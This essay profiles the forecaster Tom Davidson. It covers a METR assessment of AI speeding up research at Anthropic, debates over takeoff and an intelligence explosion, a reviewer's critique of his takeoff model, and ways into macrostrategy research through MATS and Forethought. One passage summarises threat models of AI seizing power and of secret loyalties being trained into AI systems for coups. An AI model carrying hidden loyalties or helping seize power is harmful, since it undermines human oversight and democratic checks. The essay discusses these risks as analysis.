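Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The published benchmark trend supports the claim that progress has sped up, but the claim that AI is the main cause depends largely on METR's judgement of unpublished evidence.

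If METR is right, AI must be multiplying researchers' labour by much more than two. Cotra explained why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). (She now works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) Training compute was growing no faster than before, so algorithms had to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Better algorithms depend on compute for experiments as well as researchers' labour. If the two are equally important, labour has to increase by roughly the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as research accelerates, which raised her rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimated the increase at about twelve times.

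Squaring the speed-up is equivalent to setting ρ to zero in the formula above, which means compute never imposes a ceiling. Making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast then takes about six times the labour, compared with about eleven times if ρ is −0.4. So if compute bottlenecks are tighter than Cotra's basic calculation assumes, AI must already be contributing more labour than that calculation implies.

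### How Davidson changed his mind

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, responded on 18 November. He separated two conclusions that readers might draw. One was that AI would automate AI R&D sooner than he had thought, and he updated strongly in that direction: AI was already speeding up research much more than he had realised, and was itself improving faster. The other was that progress would go on accelerating after full automation. Here he made only a moderate update, which he explained by dividing the feedback loop into stages:

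higher ECI → more research labour → more total research effort → higher ECI

He now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he used to. Anthropic's models had made about two years' worth of progress on the index, and he would have expected that to produce far less extra labour.

His view of the second stage, where compute bottlenecks would appear, changed only slightly. A doubling of the pace without faster growth in training compute counts against the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps. It does not test the more moderate view he finds more plausible, that compute caps the speed-up at several times today's pace, because a doubling cannot show whether there is a ceiling at, say, five times. METR foresaw no significant bottlenecks over the next year, but it was not confident, and Anthropic had redacted its analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

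The last stage also looked a little stronger to Davidson, because some of the progress seemed to have come from AI becoming easier to improve. He argued that anyone who accepts the faster pace but doubts that AI supplied the labour must believe more strongly that AI had become easier to improve. This doesn't follow if hiring or compute for experiments had also sped up. The exception matters because METR's confident statement was about training compute, whereas a bottleneck would be felt in experiments.

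Overall, he thought an intelligence explosion had become more likely but "could still go either way", and he gave no probability. He added that automating AI research would make progress much faster even if the pace did not keep increasing, a point he and Eth had made in 2025.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, reacted more strongly to the same report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the probability of this below 4%. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Once that exists, a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance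 that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

One of their methods was a simple model of Davidson's, which predicts superintelligence in about a year. But that result assumes a software intelligence explosion, and he is unsure whether one will happen. They also used several methods that do not depend on his model, and most of those pointed to 2027 or 2028 for the superhuman researcher.

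Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more sceptical than Davidson. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a podcast with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, Erdil put the chance of a software-driven explosion within three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He doubts that better AI could keep getting large gains from fixed compute and real-world data over many orders of magnitude, and thinks the evidence is too weak to justify high confidence. Kokotajlo expects weaknesses such as inefficient learning from data to disappear fairly quickly once AI does the research.

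Davidson's 60% from 2025 is not directly comparable with Erdil's 10–20%. Erdil's figure requires AI to automate research within three years and the feedback loop to be strong, whereas Davidson assumes the automation, so they could agree about the loop's strength and still give very different numbers. Davidson's caution about the loop seems justified on the evidence published so far, because Anthropic's experience bears much more on how close automation is than on what would follow it.

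### Who would control the AI?

In 2023 Davidson's main fear was that AI systems themselves would seize power. He has since given more attention to the risk that people might use AI to do so. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), he, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that advanced AI could remove one of the oldest protections against tyranny. A would-be dictator needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they can refuse, but AI could do their work instead. A head of state could insist on military AI that obeys him personally, or a company insider could train a secret loyalty into systems that governments later adopt. A small group might also keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan a coup. A software intelligence explosion would make the danger worse, because one company could pull far ahead of everyone else in months. Davidson discussed the paper's argument in his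 second 80,000 Hours interview, also in April 2025.

If AI replaces people who might have refused an order, it matters a great deal which orders the AI is trained to refuse. In March 2026 Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill published *The importance of AI character*, on the values and dispositions that developers give their systems, followed by *AI should (sometimes) be proactively prosocial*. Davidson then wrote on his own about how AI should behave when advising people on important decisions, and in October about hard cases in designing its behaviour.

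## What did this work require, and can others enter the same way?

Davidson's earlier jobs look unusual for someone in this field, but his education looks much less so. He has a first-class master's degree in physics and philosophy from Oxford, according to his biography at MATS, a fellowship that places new AI safety researchers with mentors. None of his published biographies lists an economics degree, a doctorate or a research post before Open Philanthropy.

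Davidson's degree suited the work. Much of the mathematics in his reports concerns powers and growth rates, which a physics graduate can follow without much trouble, and the 2021 timelines report is close to an exercise in the philosophy of probability. Data science presumably gave him practice with code and imperfect data, though his biographies don't describe what he did. They list no comparable background in economics or machine learning, the two fields the 2023 takeoff report relies on most, and he depended on other people for those.

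### Who built the takeoff model

The report has one author, but many people worked on it. In the acknowledgements, Davidson thanks the researcher Carl Shulman for introducing many of the core ideas but doesn't specify which ones, so an outsider can't tell how much of the design was Davidson's own. Jaime Sevilla, Eduardo Infante Roldán and others at Epoch coded the simulation and built its "playground", a web page where readers can change the inputs and see the results.

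Another 27 people gave feedback, including the economists Anton Korinek and Jakub Growiec, as well as Erdil and Kokotajlo, who in 2026 still disagreed about a software intelligence explosion. Davidson evidently also collected comments from people who did not share his expectations.

He also borrowed the economics, applying semi-endogenous growth theory and the CES model, both well established, to AI research instead of inventing his own equations. This gave economists something familiar to check, but he also inherited some awkward assumptions, such as a fixed list of tasks for AI to take over, even though new tasks keep appearing.

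Davidson made the report easy to disagree with. Anyone who thought an input was wrong could change it in the playground, and two years later Crox updated the model with newer figures. Davidson also put the simulation's results and his own probabilities in separate tables, so a reader who distrusts his judgement can still use the results. He headed the table of probabilities "Beliefs of the author" and described them as "still massively in flux".

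### What one reviewer thought

Reviewers of the draft answered a set questionnaire about which parts they had read, how their view of takeoff differed from the one in the report, and whether publishing the report might be harmful. They also had to summarise the method in their own words, which is a quick way to check whether a reviewer has understood it.

One unnamed reviewer's answers are public as *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*. The reviewer had read the summaries and a few sections closely and skimmed the rest. They found the report very thought-provoking and "close to the best that can be done" with this kind of analysis. They also compared it to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity or aircraft.

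The reviewer then graded the report's faults by severity. One of the most serious concerned the evidence for the effective FLOP gap, the extra compute needed to get from 20% automation to AGI. Some of that evidence was about how much compute it takes to improve within a single field, such as going from beginner to champion at Go. The reviewer doubted its relevance, because the gap depends on how much harder some kinds of work are for AI than others.

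Several of Davidson's other arguments gave only a minimum size for the gap, but he seemed to be averaging them. If one measurement shows that a wall is at least two metres high and another shows that it is at least four, the wall is at least four metres high, not three. By this reasoning, his best guess of four orders of magnitude was probably too low.

Another serious criticism concerned algorithms. In Davidson's model, a better algorithm multiplies effective compute by the same factor at any scale. The reviewer cited a comparison of transformers with LSTMs, an older design for language models, in which the transformer's advantage grew with scale. If C₀ is the amount of compute at which the two perform equally well, then beyond that point

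LSTM compute needed / C₀ = (transformer compute / C₀)^1.18

The largest training runs of the time used roughly 10²⁴ FLOP, and Davidson thought AGI might need 10³⁶. Scaling a transformer over that range multiplies its compute by 10¹², while an LSTM's compute would have to grow by a factor of about 10¹⁴·² to keep up. The transformer's advantage therefore grows by a further factor of about 150, which a fixed multiplier doesn't capture. Davidson and Tillman were still discussing advances whose benefit grows with compute in 2026.

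The reviewer also suggested testing the model further by starting it in 2012 to see how well it predicted the following decade, and by picking out some surprising early predictions that people could check by about 2027. A test on past data might have drawn more attention to the model's low assumption about algorithmic progress.

The reviewer thought there was a good chance that takeoff would come sooner and go faster than the report suggested. They were thinking of new techniques like "chain of thought", in which a language model works through a problem in steps. They did not think Davidson's model could represent such techniques. But if progress followed something like his model, they thought takeoff could be slower than he predicted, because of the larger gap.

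Some of the reviewer's advice matches what Davidson published. The draft's default settings ignored the option of replacing some training compute with more compute for running the AI. The final version includes this option and sends readers to the playground before the summary. Other criticisms still apply, since Davidson kept his best guess for the gap and did not add deployment delays to the model.

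A newcomer could copy most of these working habits at home. Finding a team of programmers and 27 well-informed readers would be much harder, and Davidson had Open Philanthropy's backing when he found his.

### What employers ask for now

Work like Davidson's is now often called macrostrategy research, or research on which large questions about humanity's future matter most and how to approach them. In April 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Macrostrategy research* reviewed it as a career and found that academic jobs require a PhD but jobs elsewhere have no essential prerequisites. Employers care more about whether someone can make progress alone on a vague question and write up the answer clearly. Quantitative skill helps with some questions but isn't always necessary.

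However, the same review estimates that only dozens of people do dedicated macrostrategy research on AI. There are few jobs, and employers are very selective. Working independently is possible but usually less effective, because it's harder to get feedback and reach people who might act on the results. Zershaaneh, who posted a summary of the review on the Effective Altruism Forum, described previous research experience as "very helpful". Davidson apparently had none in 2020, although the review lists both physics and philosophy as useful subjects.

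Forethought's own hiring fits this picture. Its job advert *(Senior) Research Fellow*, for a round that closed on 2 November 2025, offered two levels of job. Senior fellows needed a strong record of original research and their own ideas about what to work on, and would normally earn £130,000–150,000 in the UK. Research fellows, on £80,000–105,000, could still be developing their views. They needed strong quantitative and conceptual reasoning, and had to have become "obsessed with a project" and done it well, most likely in research but possibly in another field.

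Davidson is now a senior fellow at Forethought. With his 2020 record, he could have applied only for the junior post, and he might have faced stiff competition even for that. Mia Taylor joined as a research fellow shortly before that hiring round. Forethought's staff biography, *Mia Taylor*, lists a degree in mathematics and computer science and three years at the Center on Long-Term Risk, where she became interim research director. Her appointment is only one case, but it shows that a job with no formal requirements can still go to someone with a lot of experience.

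After about six weeks, Taylor said she liked having the independence to develop her own views, working through problems with colleagues at a whiteboard, and getting detailed feedback from her manager every week. But she worried that Forethought was a bit of an echo chamber, and she sometimes missed her earlier empirical research, where she found out sooner whether her work was any good. Anyone making a similar move could spend a long time on this work without knowing whether they were good at it.

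Money also limits the number of places. During the hiring round, Forethought's director wrote in *Forethought has room for more funding* that the applicants were good and that Forethought might want to hire more of them than it could afford.

### The odds of getting a fellowship

MATS is probably the clearest way into this work for someone without a research job. Its fellows spend about ten weeks on a project with a mentor, and the programme provides a stipend and free housing. Davidson, Taylor and their colleague Fin Moorhouse mentor its Forethought stream, which covers takeoff speeds among other topics. They look for clear thinking and writing, good judgement about which questions matter, and the ability to work fairly independently. Research experience or knowledge of a field like economics is only "a bonus".

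The competition is severe. For the summer 2026 programme, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives these figures:

| Stage | All applicants | Applicants who chose Policy & Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 445 |
| Passed first screening | 1,991 | 402 |
| Reached mentor review | 804 | 201 |
| Ranked by at least one mentor's stream | 189 | 30 |
| Received an offer | 126 | 17 |

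Overall, 5.7% of MATS applicants received offers. Policy & Strategy was the closest category to Davidson's work, and 17 of the people who chose it (3.8%) received offers. Applicants could choose several categories, so some of those offers may have been for other kinds of research. MATS gives no separate figure for Forethought's stream.

MATS used to be much easier to get into. A member of its staff gives acceptance rates of 33% for summer 2022 and 4.3% for summer 2025 in *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*.

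A rejection doesn't prove much about ability, however. In MATS (2026), fellows' applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in the ratings their mentors later gave them, across three cohorts. This covers only people who got in, so it can't show how rejected applicants would have done, but selection clearly involves a lot of guesswork. Among references, those from AI safety organisations best predicted selection, and a schoolteacher is unlikely to have one. But MATS regularly accepts people who have applied several times.

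Some MATS fellows go on to work much like Davidson's. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2025) built the AI Futures Model, a newer forecast of AI timelines and takeoff. Two of the four authors, Brendan Halstead and Alex Kastner, had been MATS fellows. Their example is more useful than Davidson's to someone applying now, because they came through a programme that still exists. Forethought's stream may not run every time, though. It was part of the autumn 2026 programme, but by late November it no longer appeared on the page for MATS's *Strategy and Forecasting* track.

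### How much can one career show?

Davidson's career shows that someone could go from school teaching, by way of data science, to influential research on AI without a doctorate, but it doesn't show how likely this is. If 100 people with similar qualifications had left similar jobs to attempt this work, his story would be the same whether 50 of them succeeded or only he did. Those who failed would also be much less likely to appear on podcasts. The MATS figures do include unsuccessful applicants, but they measure the chance of getting a short fellowship, not of making a career in the field.

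His timing may also have mattered. In 2020, Open Philanthropy was willing to hire someone with no listed research experience and have senior colleagues guide him. Its successor, Coefficient Giving, now seems to have different priorities. A member of its staff writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that its AI teams are hiring grantmakers and senior generalists, and that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. Grantmaking is a very different job from spending months on a forecasting report. According to 80,000 Hours, Coefficient Giving still invites people interested in macrostrategy to get in touch, so that route may not have closed completely.

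People can find out whether the work suits them without quitting their jobs. 80,000 Hours suggests picking one research question and spending 10 or 20 hours on it, then perhaps publishing the result and asking researchers for comments. Someone with a full-time job could fit those hours into a few weekends. The first attempt probably won't produce an important discovery, but it would give a fair idea of what the work is like. If it goes well, the write-up could also support a job application.

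People can't tell from a short project whether anyone would hire them, and a longer trial is harder to fit around a job. The autumn 2026 MATS programme ran from 28 September to 4 December, according to MATS's *Strategy and Forecasting* page, so a teacher would have needed to take leave or resign during term. MATS planned to send offers by mid-November for the programme starting in January 2027, so applicants could at least keep their jobs until they knew whether they had got in.
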